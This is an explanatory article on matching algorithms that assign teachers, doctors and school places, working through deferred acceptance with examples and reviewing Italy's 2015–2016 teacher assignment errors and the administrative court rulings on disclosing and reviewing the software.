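# Disclosure and appeal when algorithms assign teachers, doctors and university places

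## How do matching systems assign teachers, doctors and students?

An allocation algorithm is a computer procedure that assigns people to a limited number of posts or places. Education ministries use these algorithms to move teachers between state schools, health systems to send new doctors to training posts, and admissions authorities to fill schools and university courses. Each candidate submits a preference list of the posts or places she wants, usually in order. She also has a priority for each one, which is her rank relative to other candidates and may depend on exam scores, seniority, family grounds, residence or a lottery. The algorithm uses all the candidates' preferences and priorities to give each person at most one placement. Most of these systems apply rules that officials set in advance, without using machine learning or predicting who will teach or study well.

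Matching systems are also common. *The Rise of Coordinated Choice and Assignment Systems in Education Markets* (Neilson, 2024), a background paper for the World Bank, reviewed 149 countries and found that 60 percent use at least one such system for school or university places, a number that has almost doubled in a decade. Italy, France, Portugal, Turkey, Peru, Ecuador and Mexico are among the countries that assign teachers centrally, according to *When Geography Shapes Preferences* (Cavallo and Doğan, 2024). The American match for hospital interns has used a version of deferred acceptance, the procedure worked through below, since 1998, according to *School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003).

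### Why the state does the placing

In an ordinary labour market an unpopular job has to pay more, but state schools mostly cannot do this. The Italian government and the teachers' unions agree a national salary scale, and no teacher bargains individually. Most vacancies are in the north and most teachers have family in the south, but northern schools that struggle to recruit cannot pay more than southern ones. The ministry can instead offer teachers the chance to move, and Cavallo and Doğan report that about 100,000 tenured teachers apply for a transfer every year. School places raise the same problem. Che, Grenet and He (2025) point out in *Allocating Students to Schools* that tuition fees could in theory reduce demand for a popular school to the number of places available, but that this would contradict the principle of free public education.

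Without a price, some other rule has to decide who gets an oversubscribed post. Letting each school decide separately tends to work badly. Before 2004, applicants to New York City's public high schools could list five programmes out of more than 600. Some received several offers while others waited. After the permitted rounds of offers, officials assigned most of the remaining applicants by hand to schools near their homes. A central system collects all the lists before making any offers, so nobody has to guess who will accept which offer.

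State or local law, rather than the school's own preference, usually sets the priorities in these systems, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez stress. The law may favour siblings, for instance, or children who live within walking distance. Doctors can be different, since a hospital may rank applicants by its own judgement. Italian courts have treated respect for teachers' priorities as an expression of the constitutional principles of equal treatment and merit. So a teacher who misses a post that went to someone with lower priority can say that the state withheld something she was entitled to. Courts have also expected the rule to be written down. In 2001 the Supreme Court of Mississippi held that it was "arbitrary and capricious" for a school district to refuse a pupil's transfer under a policy of which it had no written record.

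### Where an error can enter

A placement depends on four layers, and it matters a good deal for an appeal which of them went wrong.

Matching systems rely on data about each candidate, such as years of service, an address, an exam mark or a claim to care for a relative. Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, mention that English authorities withdrew school offers after investigating false addresses, and that admissions were cancelled in Ahmedabad, India, after families misreported their income. A clerk's typing error can do the same damage.

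The ranking rule then turns a candidate's file into a priority. It sets how many points a candidate earns for each year of service and whether family grounds outrank seniority. The ranking can be unlawful even if every fact in the file is correct.

The matching rule then turns priorities and preference lists into placements. Here too, a ministry can apply its rule faithfully and still reach an unlawful result. Italy's variant of deferred acceptance, for example, can pass over a teacher with higher priority because she listed a whole district instead of a single school.

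The last component is the program, the source code that carries out the rules stated in words. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) describes two errors. In Gothenburg in 2020, a new computerised system miscalculated how close pupils lived to schools, and nearly 450 assignments came out wrong. In Boston, a grading-system error affected more than 100 applicants to selective schools in 2019 and 2020. Some missed places they had earned, and others got in without being eligible. The Boston error could be classed as bad data or a bad program, and real cases are often hard to classify.

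### One merit list

In a simple example, three teachers, Ada, Bruno and Carla, are to be matched to three posts, one each in Bari, Rome and Milan. Ada and Bruno both want Bari first, then Rome, then Milan. Carla wants Rome first, then Bari, then Milan.

Suppose first that the ministry ranks all three on a single merit list, in the order Bruno, Ada, Carla:

1. Bruno gets his first choice, Bari.
2. Ada also wanted Bari, which is gone, so she gets Rome.
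3. Carla gets what remains, Milan.

Economists call this rule a serial dictatorship. It goes through the candidates in one fixed order and gives each their best remaining choice. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, and no two teachers would both want to swap afterwards, because whoever came earlier in the order could have had the other's post. Carla can also check her own placement by hand if she knows the merit list and what the people above her received.

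A single list cannot represent priorities that differ from post to post. An Italian teacher has priority over teachers from elsewhere for schools in her current municipality, and also for schools in her current province, so she may rank first for a post in Bari but much lower for one in Rome.

### Deferred acceptance with three teachers

In the example below, each post has its own order of priority. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez took the example from the economist Alvin Roth, and it is shown here with names and cities in place of symbols.

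| Post | Highest priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bari | Carla | Bruno | Ada |
| Rome | Ada | Carla | Bruno |
| Milan | Ada | Carla | Bruno |

Deferred acceptance works in rounds. Candidates start by applying to their first choice. The algorithm provisionally gives each post's places to the applicants with the highest priority, and the others apply to the next post on their lists. A later applicant with higher priority can displace someone who has a provisional place. Placements become final only when no one is left to reapply.

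| Round | New applications | Held after the round | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada and Bruno to Bari, Carla to Rome | Bruno in Bari, Carla in Rome | Ada |
| 2 | Ada to Rome | Bruno in Bari, Ada in Rome | Carla |
| 3 | Carla to Bari | Carla in Bari, Ada in Rome | Bruno |
| 4 | Bruno to Rome | Carla in Bari, Ada in Rome | Bruno |
| 5 | Bruno to Milan | Carla in Bari, Ada in Rome, Bruno in Milan | nobody |

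Ada is assigned to Rome, Carla to Bari and Bruno to Milan. Acceptance is "deferred" because a teacher can still lose a place in a later round, as Bruno lost Bari after holding it for two rounds.

The usual test of whether this is fair to Bruno is justified envy, which a candidate has when they prefer a post held by someone with lower priority for it. Bruno would prefer Bari or Rome, but Carla, who holds Bari, and Ada, who holds Rome, have higher priority than he does for those posts. Ada and Carla would each prefer the other's post, but each has lower priority for it than its holder. So all three would prefer another post, but none of them has justified envy.

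Gale and Shapley (1962, reprinted 2013), who first published the procedure in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, explained why this result holds beyond the example. If a candidate prefers some post to the one she received, she must have applied to it earlier and lost it to someone with higher priority. After that, the post can pass only to candidates with even higher priority, so its final holder also outranks her. They also proved that every candidate does at least as well under this procedure as under any other stable assignment. An assignment is stable, roughly, when it contains no justified envy and leaves no post empty that a candidate would prefer to her own.

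### The swap that would please two of them

Ada has Rome and wants Bari, while Carla has Bari and wants Rome. If they swapped posts, both would have their first choice, and Bruno would be no worse off because he would still be in Milan.

But Bruno would then have justified envy of Ada, because he prefers Bari to Milan and has priority over her for Bari. Deferred acceptance therefore rules out the swap, even though it would benefit two of the teachers without making the third worse off. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez use the example to show that eliminating justified envy can conflict with efficiency. They also describe top trading cycles, a rule that would make the exchange by letting candidates in effect trade their high priorities with one another. Authorities seldom choose it. Neilson found it in 2 percent of the countries with coordinated secondary-school systems and in none of those with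 coordinated primary or higher education.

In *Exchange Rights and Vacancy Priorities*, Ekici and Yenmez (2026) describe public employers in Spain, Turkey, Colombia and Algeria that fill vacancies by priority and also let staff exchange posts by agreement. They study the common arrangement in which the post a successful applicant leaves is not available in the current round. They prove that, even with only two employees and one vacancy, there may be no assignment that respects both the exchange and the priority if both employees may apply for the vacancy and may also exchange with each other. The authority then has to change who may apply or who may swap.

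The efficiency of deferred acceptance varies between real systems. Cantillon, Chen and Pereyra (2022) compared school districts and found that a version of it was close to efficient in Ghent's elementary schools, but less so in New Orleans. Assigning teachers seems harder. In *The Design of Teacher Assignment*, Combe, Tercieux and Terrier (2022) found that a modified deferred acceptance that authorities use for teachers was neither fair nor efficient. Other rules did much better when tested with preferences estimated from French applications.

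If Ada appeals over the missed swap, she is challenging a policy, because the program made no mistake. Someone decided that Bruno's priority for Bari counts even when he will not get Bari. Ada can dispute that decision, but rereading her file will not settle whether it was right.

### Misstating preferences, and cutoffs

A matching rule is strategy-proof if no candidate can gain by misstating her preferences. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for candidates. Suppose Ada misstates her preferences by listing Bari, then Milan, then Rome. She applies to Bari, loses to Bruno in the first round as before, and goes to Milan instead of Rome, which she prefers and would have got with a truthful list.

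By contrast, when Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez wrote, Boston used a rule now often called immediate acceptance. It fills posts from first choices and makes those placements final before using any second choices. If everyone lists their true preferences, Bruno gets Bari and Carla gets Rome immediately. Ada has the highest priority for Rome but finds it taken and gets Milan. She would have got Rome if she had lied and listed it first. Neilson found immediate acceptance in half of the countries with coordinated primary-school systems, which means many families face the same problem.

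Strategy-proofness also holds less often than the theorem suggests, because authorities often limit how many choices a candidate can list. If each teacher could name only one post, Ada would do better to name Rome than Bari even under deferred acceptance. According to Sirguiado and Xie, who rely on Neilson's data, more than 80 percent of centralised primary and secondary systems have some such limit. A candidate who followed advice to list their true preferences and was left unassigned may have a fair complaint about that advice.

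The result can also be described using cutoffs, where a cutoff is the lowest priority admitted to a post or course. Bari's cutoff is first place, because Carla holds the only post. Rome's is also first place, and Milan's is third. Each teacher gets the post they most prefer among those whose cutoffs they meet. Ada misses Bari's cutoff but meets Rome's, Carla misses Rome's but meets Bari's, and Bruno meets only Milan's. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) describes deferred acceptance for two colleges in this way. Cutoffs let a candidate check a placement without knowing anyone's name. If Ada and Carla had swapped posts, Bari's cutoff would have dropped to third place, and Bruno, who is second there, could have seen that he had grounds to complain.

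Cutoffs come out of the matching, though. Nobody sets them in advance, and they move when anyone's list or priority changes.

### A mistake in someone else's file

Suppose the table of priorities contains an error. Bruno should rank third for Bari, behind Ada, but a clerk credited him with years he never worked.

When the procedure is run again with the correct order, Ada and Bruno both apply to Bari, and this time Ada gets the place. Bruno then applies to Rome, but Carla outranks him and keeps her place there, so he is assigned to Milan. Everyone except Bruno gets their first choice.

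So the clerk's error kept Ada and Carla from their preferred posts, while Bruno, whose file contains the error, goes to Milan either way. He has no reason to complain and may never notice. The test for justified envy does not reveal the error either. Even with Bruno's priority corrected, the original assignment (Ada in Rome, Carla in Bari) contains no justified envy, because Ada has the highest priority for Rome and Carla for Bari. But it is worse for both of them than the assignment the rule should have produced.

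Bansal and colleagues describe a similar case in which one pupil's false claim at one school, if accepted, decides which of two other pupils ends up without a place, even though one of those two never applied to that school. They conclude that checking only the people who provisionally win places can miss a false claim that mattered, because a claimant who ends up with nothing may already have displaced someone else. Not every claim needs checking, since a claim can affect a school's choice at a given step only if it could decide whether the school admits or rejects the claimant then, as Bruno's did in the first round.

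### Rule, code, data and reasons

Candidates who demand "the algorithm" may be asking for any of four things. Ada's case shows how much each would help her after the clerk's error.

Disclosing the rule means describing the ranking rule and the matching rule in words. Without this description, Ada cannot tell what should have happened, and it is often missing. Neilson classified the matching rule as "unclear" in 46 percent of countries with coordinated higher education systems, because the public description was inadequate or the system was a hybrid that fitted no category. But the description would not be enough for Ada to find Bruno's file.

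Disclosure of the source code would let her, or an expert she hired, check whether the program follows the rule. That check might catch a fault like the one in Gothenburg, but the code in her case has no faults.

Ada needs data to check her assignment, and most of it is about other people. The Italian ministry publishes, for each school, the teachers assigned there with their scores and other priority rights. Ada could look up Bari and confirm that Carla outranks her. The error is in Bruno's standing for Bari, which she could not see because he would be listed under Milan. To rerun the whole procedure, she would need every candidate's preference list and every priority, and releasing those would raise privacy concerns. The matching rule determines how much a candidate can detect from partial data, or from a proof supplied in place of the data.

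Finally, the ministry might give Ada the reasons for her own placement. It could tell her, accurately, that she did not get Bari because Carla has higher priority for it. But if Bruno's file were corrected, Carla would go to Rome and Ada would get the post, even though Carla would still have higher priority for Bari.

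## Why did Italy's 2015 and 2016 teacher assignments produce wrong results?

Italy's education ministry ran two large teacher assignments under Law 107, a school reform of July 2015, and teachers challenged both in court. The first, in autumn 2015, gave permanent jobs to teachers on temporary contracts. The second, in summer 2016, moved permanent teachers to new posts around the country. Both used software that applied fixed rules. *Le contentieux des actes pris sur la base d’algorithmes* (Mancosu, 2019) calls such software "procedural", meaning that every possible input has one set output.

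The wrong results could have come from the order in which the ministry released posts, the program that ran the 2016 transfers, or the matching rule that Italy uses every year. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others, though people tend to blame "the algorithm" for everything.

### The hiring plan of 2015

The education minister, Stefania Giannini, said the plan covered 102,000 posts in an interview that the news site Blitz Quotidiano reported in September 2015. By then 29,000 teachers had signed their contracts. Another 55,000 were to follow by mid-November, in extra posts meant to strengthen what schools could offer. Giannini said 10 to 15 percent of the new staff would have to move, no more than in earlier years, and would get a permanent job in exchange.

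The ministry filled the posts in lettered phases. Phase B covered the whole country, and candidates had to rank all of Italy's provinces, about 100 of them. Orizzonte Scuola, a news site for teachers, reported in August 2015 that anyone who refused a post in the national phase would lose their place in the provincial rankings from which the state hires. It suggested that the phase might fail because these conditions were so unattractive to candidates, whose average age was 41.

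The ministry sent out 8,776 offers in phase B. By the day before the September deadline, 93.4 percent of recipients had accepted and only 16 had refused, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Critics spoke of a "deportation" of teachers. The minister objected to the word.

Phase C followed in the autumn and supplied the 55,000 extra posts.

### Posts that opened too late

Suppose two teachers live in Naples and teach the same subject, and one ranks above the other. In phase B the only post left in their subject is in Milan, and the higher-ranked teacher gets it. The lower-ranked teacher stays on the list. In phase C a post opens in Naples, and the lower-ranked teacher gets it because the higher-ranked teacher is no longer a candidate.

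Each phase is correct on its own, with the ministry offering the available posts to the people highest on the list, much as a serial dictatorship would. The justified envy appears only when the two phases are compared. The higher-ranked teacher could not have avoided it by listing her preferences more strategically, since she had to list every province. She could have turned down Milan and hoped for Naples only by risking her place in the rankings for a post that did not exist yet.

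The difference in the number of posts between phases made this worse. Teachers with enough priority for phase B shared fewer than 9,000 offers, while those who missed out could wait for a phase with about six times as many posts. Teachers from phase B later took this complaint to the administrative courts. It is unclear how many of them lost a local post to someone ranked below them, and the minister's litigation figures don't settle this because they concern the 2016 transfers.

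The ministry could have prevented this only by releasing all the posts together or letting phase B teachers compete again in phase C, not by using better software. Giannini ruled out repeating any completed phase and told the new teachers they could ask to move after three years.

### The transfer round of 2016

As it turned out, they could ask the following spring. Law 107 also provided for a special transfer plan, based on paragraphs 73 and 108 of its first article, according to a later order from the ministry, MIUR (2017) (MIUR is the ministry's Italian acronym). The ministry issued the rules for the round on 8 April 2016 and signed an agreement with the unions the same day. It published the results for primary schools on 29 July, and the moves took effect on 1 September. These dates come from a claimant's court filing that FLC CGIL Napoli, the Naples branch of a teachers' union, put online.

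The round was open to established teachers who wanted to change province and to those who had just joined under the hiring plan. Its phases, lettered A to D, were separate from those of the hiring plan. Under the agreement with the unions, phase C of the transfers was for teachers whom the ministry had hired from its permanent rankings in phases B and C of the hiring plan. MIUR's *Guida alla compilazione della domanda online*, a manual for applicants, splits phase B of the transfers into three parts. In transfer phases B, C and D, the ministry assigned teachers to an *ambito territoriale*, an area smaller than a province that contains several schools.

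The manual names the contractors as HPE Services Italia and Finmeccanica. Chiusi (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, reports that the system cost €444,000.

Estimates of the damage depend on what was counted. Chiusi reports a union's estimate that the system sent at least 5,000 teachers to the wrong place. In September 2016 Giannini told a parliamentary committee that about 3,000 teachers, or 2.4 percent of applicants, were going to court over violated priorities. She added that earlier years had brought 1,000 to 1,200 cases on average, and that there was "probably a more structural issue". Cavallo and Doğan, who report her statement, note that she did not explain the source of the problem. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of errors, because some teachers with a good case never sue and some who sue were placed correctly.

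The claimants in Consiglio di Stato (2019), a ruling by Italy's highest administrative court, were teachers hired in phase C of the hiring plan. They complained that the transfer round had used an unknown algorithm that had not worked properly. In 2023, a judge in Bari was still upholding criticisms of the 2016 round, according to the law journal La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023).

### What the engineers found in the code

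Gilda, a teachers' union, asked the ministry for the algorithm. The ministry refused on 15 September 2016, and the union challenged the refusal before TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome, which ordered disclosure. Gilda and its lawyer then hired four engineers to study the source code the ministry handed over. The engineers' report, which Chiusi dates to June 2017, is therefore evidence commissioned by one party to the dispute. Gilda quotes the report at length in a statement published by Molise Tabloid.

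The engineers found that phase A of the program was written in COBOL, a language dating from around 1960, and the other phases in C. They thought the code was far too long and convoluted for a fairly simple task. It looked to them as if several programmers with different habits had worked on it over the years. Some lines were missing from the listing.

The engineers also reported that the ministry had not given them the technical specifications or the files that the program calls on, and had not documented the structure of the database. They could not establish whether the ministry or its contractor had prepared the input data, such as the rankings and the teachers' details. They concluded that these gaps made it impossible to check fully how the program had moved teachers around the country.

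The quoted passages are mostly about bad programming style, and none identifies an instruction that sent a teacher to the wrong area. The engineers argue that long programs tend to contain more errors, which is a reason to suspect a fault but doesn't locate one. Gilda nevertheless said the report left little doubt that the algorithm was responsible. Gilda also said that the input data had been handled wrongly, although the engineers complained that they could not tell how the data had been handled.

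Later accounts make the report sound even more conclusive. Chiusi writes that it explained exactly why the mistakes happened, and mentions the possibility that someone chose COBOL to shield the program from scrutiny. Italy has assigned teachers centrally since at least the 1970s, so the ministry may instead have just kept using an old program. That is a guess, but it fits the engineers' impression that many people had worked on the code over many years. Huyskes, in *The Machinery of Government*, attributes the harshest description of the code ("confusing", "redundant") to a technical report from the court, but the words come from the union's experts.

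The fault may well still have been in the parts of the program that the ministry did not disclose, which the engineers could not examine.

### Did a first preference beat a higher score?

Chiusi alleges that the system went by teachers' preferences and ignored their scores, when it should have dealt with teachers in order of score.

A ministry defence brief from a 2016 labour case in Cremona, which FLC CGIL Napoli put online, gives this some support. The ministry said several colleagues had obtained transfers the claimant wanted partly because they had listed the areas in question as their first and second preferences, and she had not.

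This answer would be valid under immediate acceptance, the rule that Boston once used for its schools, but not under deferred acceptance. Under deferred acceptance, a teacher who applies to her fifth choice competes there on her priority alone and can displace someone who listed the same area first. So the 2016 program may have let the order of preference override the score, at least in some phases. It is hard to say whether someone specified this or a programmer introduced it by accident without the complete code and its specifications.

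The same brief shows how a correct placement can look wrong. Two of the colleagues had entered the profession through a 2012 competition, whereas the claimant had entered through the permanent rankings. Another two had moved to posts for specialist English teachers. A teacher who compared only names and scores would have counted all four placements as errors.

### Yielding to a more specific request

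Cavallo and Doğan found a different problem, this time in the published rules. In Italy's yearly transfer round, a teacher can list a single school or a whole municipality, district or province. If she lists an area, the ministry treats her as equally happy with any school in it, and the algorithm tries the schools one at a time in an official order.

Suppose she and another teacher compete for the same school, which he has listed by name. The collective agreement on transfers gives him the place, "albeit with a lower score", as long as another school in the area she listed still has a free place. The idea is that she can go to that school instead and won't mind.

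This often works well. Suppose two schools each have one place, and one teacher would accept either while another wants only the first. It would be wasteful to give the first school to the teacher who would accept either. But the algorithm checks whether a place is free at that moment, and that place may be gone by the next round.

This example is from their paper, with names added. Four teachers work at the Rossini school in Gallipoli and want to leave. The Dante and Manzoni schools in Lecce and the Verdi school in Gallipoli have one place each.

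| Teacher | Preference list |
|---|---|
| Dario | any school in Lecce |
| Elena | Dante |
| Fabio | Verdi, then Manzoni |
| Gaia | Verdi |

Dario has the highest priority for Dante, ahead of Elena. Fabio has the highest priority for Manzoni, and Gaia for Verdi.

| Round | New applications | Held after the round | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dario and Elena to Dante, Fabio and Gaia to Verdi | Elena in Dante, Gaia in Verdi | Dario, Fabio |
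| 2 | Dario and Fabio to Manzoni | Elena in Dante, Fabio in Manzoni, Gaia in Verdi | Dario |

In the first round Dario outranks Elena for Dante, but he gives way to her because Manzoni is still empty. In the second round Fabio, who has just lost Verdi, also applies to Manzoni and beats him. Dario has run out of schools in Lecce and stays at Rossini. Elena keeps a place for which he had higher priority, so he has justified envy.

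Dario would have got Dante if he had listed it by name. The rule is therefore not strategy-proof, and some teachers seem to have realised this. Cavallo and Doğan quote a teacher on an online forum who wanted to return to her family in Catania and would have accepted a post in any municipality in the province. She had heard that specific requests were more likely to succeed, and asked how to find out which schools had free places so that she could name them. An education website was advising teachers to list their preferences in order.

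This rule is set out openly in an agreement that the ministry negotiates with the unions. MIUR's *Contratto Collettivo Nazionale Integrativo concernente la mobilità del personale docente* (2019), which covers the years that Cavallo and Doğan studied, lists Gilda among the unions that took part in the negotiations.

### The proposed repair

Cavallo and Doğan would still let teachers yield, but only when it is safe. Their version takes all the applications to a province together and calculates the largest number of teachers it could place. If removing one teacher's application would lower that number, they call the teacher "critical". A critical teacher has a place in every assignment that fills as many posts as possible, so she can let someone else go first and still get a place at that stage.

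In the first round of the example, the province can place three of the four teachers. Without Dario it could place only two, because nobody else has asked for Manzoni yet. He is critical, so he provisionally takes Manzoni and Elena takes Dante. In the second round Fabio applies to Manzoni. The province could now fill all three places without Dario, so he is no longer critical and his priority counts again. He takes Dante, Fabio takes Manzoni, and Elena stays at Rossini. She still wants Dante, but Dario outranks her for it.

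This procedure is provably strategy-proof and free of justified envy. In practice, its strategy-proofness is limited because teachers can list only 15 items and must still decide which to include.

They measured the benefit using ministry data from the rounds for 2019–20 to 2021–22. Areas made up between 19 and 24 percent of teachers' first choices. They then ran the procedures on applications from preschool teachers, who were easier to model because there are fewer types of preschool post. Their repair gave 3.87 percent of these teachers a better result and made none worse off.

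But that comparison is with ordinary deferred acceptance, in which nobody yields. Against the rule that Italy actually uses, the result is much less comfortable:

| Preschool teachers | Share |
|---|---|
| Do better under the current rule | 37.7% |
| Do better under the repair | 0.4% |
| Have a priority violated under the current rule | 12.9% |
| Have a priority violated under the repair | 0% |

More than a third of the teachers would be worse off after the change. Most of the 1,310 teachers whose priorities the current rule violates would gain nothing, since they make up 12.9 percent of teachers and only 0.4 percent would do better. A teacher can be right that a colleague with lower priority holds the post she wants, and still not get it when the ministry runs a fair procedure, because someone with higher priority than hers takes it.

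The data lack information on several of the criteria that determine priority, so the true number of violations may differ. The count also relies on lists that teachers submitted under the current rule, and some teachers may have filled them in strategically.

### How much of 2016 does the yearly flaw explain?

Cavallo and Doğan's findings probably explain a minority of the wrong results. They studied ordinary rounds from later years, and they attribute the unusually high number of cases in 2016 to the special procedure.

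The minister's figures give a rough upper limit on the share of the 2016 cases that the yielding rule caused. If the rule caused all of the 1,000 to 1,200 cases in a normal year, which nobody has shown, and the same number in 2016, it would account for 33 to 40 percent of that year's 3,000 cases. The other 1,800 to 2,000 would need another cause. The 2016 round was larger than usual, but not by enough to explain the difference. If 3,000 teachers were 2.4 percent of applicants, there were about 125,000 applicants, compared with around 100,000 in a typical year, so the share going to court roughly doubled.

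This estimate could be too low. The special round included many people whom the hiring plan had just sent far from home. They may have listed large areas more often than other teachers do, and if so, the same flaw would have hurt more of them. The estimate could also be too high, because in most phases of the 2016 round the ministry was assigning teachers to areas rather than schools. The conflict in the example above, between a named school and a whole municipality, could not have arisen in that form in those phases. At most, an applicant could have lost out to someone who named a smaller area than she did.

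Rerunning the 2016 round would do much to settle the question, but Gilda's engineers could not do this because they had only part of a program and none of the data. Cavallo and Doğan could test the yearly rule because the ministry gave them the preference lists, the capacities and most of the priorities.

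## What did Italian administrative courts require of the algorithm?

Gilda's engineers could read the ministry's program only because a court had ordered the ministry to hand it over. Between 2017 and 2020, Italian judges then worked out what an authority owes people when it uses a program to decide where they will work. They had little legislation to guide them. In *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration* (2023), Galetta and Pinotti reported that Italy still had no general law on algorithmic decisions by public bodies.

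TAR Lazio hears claims against the ministry at first instance, and the Consiglio di Stato hears the appeals. Italian lawyers cite rulings by number and year, so 3769/2017 is ruling 3769 of 2017.

### Source code as an administrative document

In 2016 the ministry refused to give Gilda the source code, but it did give the union a memorandum from its contractor, HPE Services. The first five pages summarised the rules on transfers, and the rest described how the software prepared the data, assigned teachers and released the results. Gilda's lawyer objected that the memorandum was only a summary and left out some conditions in the agreement with the unions. The ministry replied that source code was not an administrative document, and that copyright protected software just as it protects books and films.

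TAR Lazio rejected both arguments in ruling 3769/2017. Law 241 of 1990, Italy's general statute on administrative procedure, lets people with a personal stake see documents that an authority holds on a matter of public interest. The law covers documents in any form, including those written by a private firm. The judges decided that the software counted as such a document because it alone determined each teacher's post. The steps an official would once have taken, and the reasons for them, now existed only in the program. Most teachers cannot read code, but the judges pointed out that the ministry had chosen to use software and that a teacher could hire a programmer.

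The court accepted that copyright probably protected the program. But copyright law protects the owner's income from a work, and a union that reads the code to defend its members takes none of that income. Gilda could use the code only for that purpose and would be liable to the owner for any other use.

The judges conceded that the memorandum let an ordinary citizen understand how the software worked, but they thought it was not enough, because it came from an interested party and nobody could find programming errors without the code. They annulled the refusal and gave the ministry 30 days to supply a copy of the code.

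This right belongs only to people with a direct, concrete and current interest in the document. Anyone can use Italy's separate right of "civic access", but an authority can refuse a request to protect intellectual property or trade secrets. The ministry might therefore have to give the code to a teacher even if it could withhold it from a journalist.

The ruling did not decide whether the transfers were lawful. TAR Lazio said it was settled that disputes about the transfers themselves belonged to the ordinary courts. But it decided some of those disputes the following year, so it may have been unclear to teachers which court to go to.

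### An objection to automation itself

In ruling 9230/2018, TAR Lazio found for teachers from phase C of the hiring plan who had ended up far from home in the 2016 transfers. It did so partly because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an unknown algorithm. The court thought computers could only be tools in a procedure that people carried out.

The same section of the court explained this objection at length in a similar case, 9224/2018, and quoted that explanation in a ruling of May 2019. A law journal published the ruling under the heading *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (TAR Lazio, 2019), or "No to the use of algorithms in administrative procedures". The judges thought an authority could not hand a procedure to an impersonal mechanism unable to weigh individual cases, however large or complicated the procedure was. In their view, even an algorithm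 that took account of everyone's qualifications and scores could never secure the guarantees of Law 241, such as the right to participate and the right to see documents. They also worried that if the ministry gave no reasons, neither the teacher nor a judge could follow how it reached its decision, which would weaken the teacher's constitutional right to defend herself in court.

The point about reasons is good, but the rest of the argument is too broad. It would rule out running deferred acceptance on a computer, however well the ministry documented it. Having officials weigh each file individually wouldn't help either, because a teacher's placement depends on what everyone else asked for.

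The second ground for ruling 9230/2018 was a fault that anyone could have found by reading the published rules, and it had nothing to do with software. Support teachers, who work with pupils with disabilities, had to stay in support posts for five years. Law 107 itself waived a three-year restriction so that other teachers could join the special transfer round, but there was no such waiver for the five-year one, so support teachers could not apply for ordinary posts. TAR Lazio found this unequal, and the Consiglio di Stato later agreed.

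### Automation accepted, with conditions

The sixth section of the Consiglio di Stato was much more favourable to the use of computers in ruling 2270 of 8 April 2019 (Consiglio di Stato, 2019). The claimants were upper secondary teachers from phase B of the hiring plan. The ministry had assigned them to distant provinces, to lower secondary schools and to subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted in their home provinces. TAR Lazio had dismissed the claim in 2016.

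The judges thought that authorities should generally be encouraged to automate decisions of this kind, including the final decision. The ministry had huge numbers of applications to process, the data were verifiable, and the criteria left no room for discretion. They reasoned that a computer would be faster than an official and could not be negligent or dishonest. They even derived a duty to automate such sorting from the constitutional principle of sound administration. *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms* (Primerano, 2026) reports that the same court had already accepted computerised procedures in 1995, partly because machines are not prone to lapses of attention during repetitive work.

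The judges held that the rule inside a program is an administrative rule even if it is written as mathematics, so it must be public, reasonable and proportionate. It must also define an outcome for every possible case, however unlikely, because the computer has no discretion. The authority must use any discretion it has when it designs the program.

The judges drew two requirements from this. The algorithm must be knowable (*conoscibile*), which covers who wrote it, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. A court must also be able to review all of this in full. The judge first checks how the program was built and how the authority entered, validated and managed the data, and then considers whether the rule itself is logical and reasonable. An appeal can therefore challenge an error in the data, the ranking rule, the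 matching rule or the code.

The judges decided the claimants' own case by treating the hiring plan as one procedure, since each teacher had made a single application for phases B and C and all the contracts had the same legal starting date. This allowed them to compare teachers across the two phases, where the justified envy appeared.

The teachers already had their remedy by then. In August 2017 the Consiglio di Stato had ordered the ministry to reconsider their cases, "beyond computer automatisms", and offer them suitable local posts in order of ranking. The ministry did so a year later, more than two and a half years after the teachers started proceedings in January 2016. The final ruling confirmed these posts and awarded €6,000 in costs, neither of which depended on anyone reading the source code.

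### Why code was not enough

The judges in ruling 2270/2019 also wanted the "technical formula" to come with an explanation that translated it into the "legal rule" behind it, in terms citizens and judges could understand. The Consiglio di Stato repeated this in its next major ruling, 8472/2019.

This may be compatible with TAR Lazio's 2017 decision, although the two seem opposed at first. In 2017 the court found a description in Italian insufficient and ordered the ministry to release the code, and a claimant may well need both the description and the code.

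Suppose a programmer reads the 2016 code and finds an instruction that favours a teacher who listed a post as her first preference over a colleague with a higher score. The programmer can confirm that the program does this, but Law 107 and the agreement with the unions determine whether it is allowed. A judge can compare the instruction with those texts only after someone has explained it in words.

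Some faults would not show up in the code. An expert could have read all of the phase B program without discovering that better posts would open in phase C. But a description would not have exposed the miscalculated distances in Gothenburg.

If an authority only has to release code, every claimant has to find someone to reconstruct the rules from it. Gilda could hire four engineers to do this, but most teachers cannot. The Consiglio di Stato instead required the authority to explain the rules itself, which seems right, since the authority presumably told the programmers what it wanted.

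### When nobody could explain the transfers

The ministry appealed against ruling 9230/2018, arguing that the algorithm simply turned its instructions into mathematics. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (Consiglio di Stato, 2019), the judges dismissed the appeal but replaced most of TAR Lazio's reasoning about the algorithm. They saw no sense in applying every detail of Law 241 mechanically to software, because parliament had passed the law before the digital revolution. They also criticised the lower court's allusions to Orwell and asked for a less emotional approach.

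| | 2270/2019 | 8472/2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Hiring plan of 2015 | Transfer round of 2016 |
| TAR Lazio had found for | The ministry | The teachers |
| Decisions suitable for an algorithm | Standardised ones without discretion | Discretionary ones as well |
| Role for people | Design, test and update the rule | Also check, confirm or overturn the result |
| What was wrong with the algorithm's use | Nobody could understand the method, and the results appeared to conflict with Law 107 | Nobody could understand the method |
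| Result | Claimants keep their new local posts | TAR Lazio's ruling stands |

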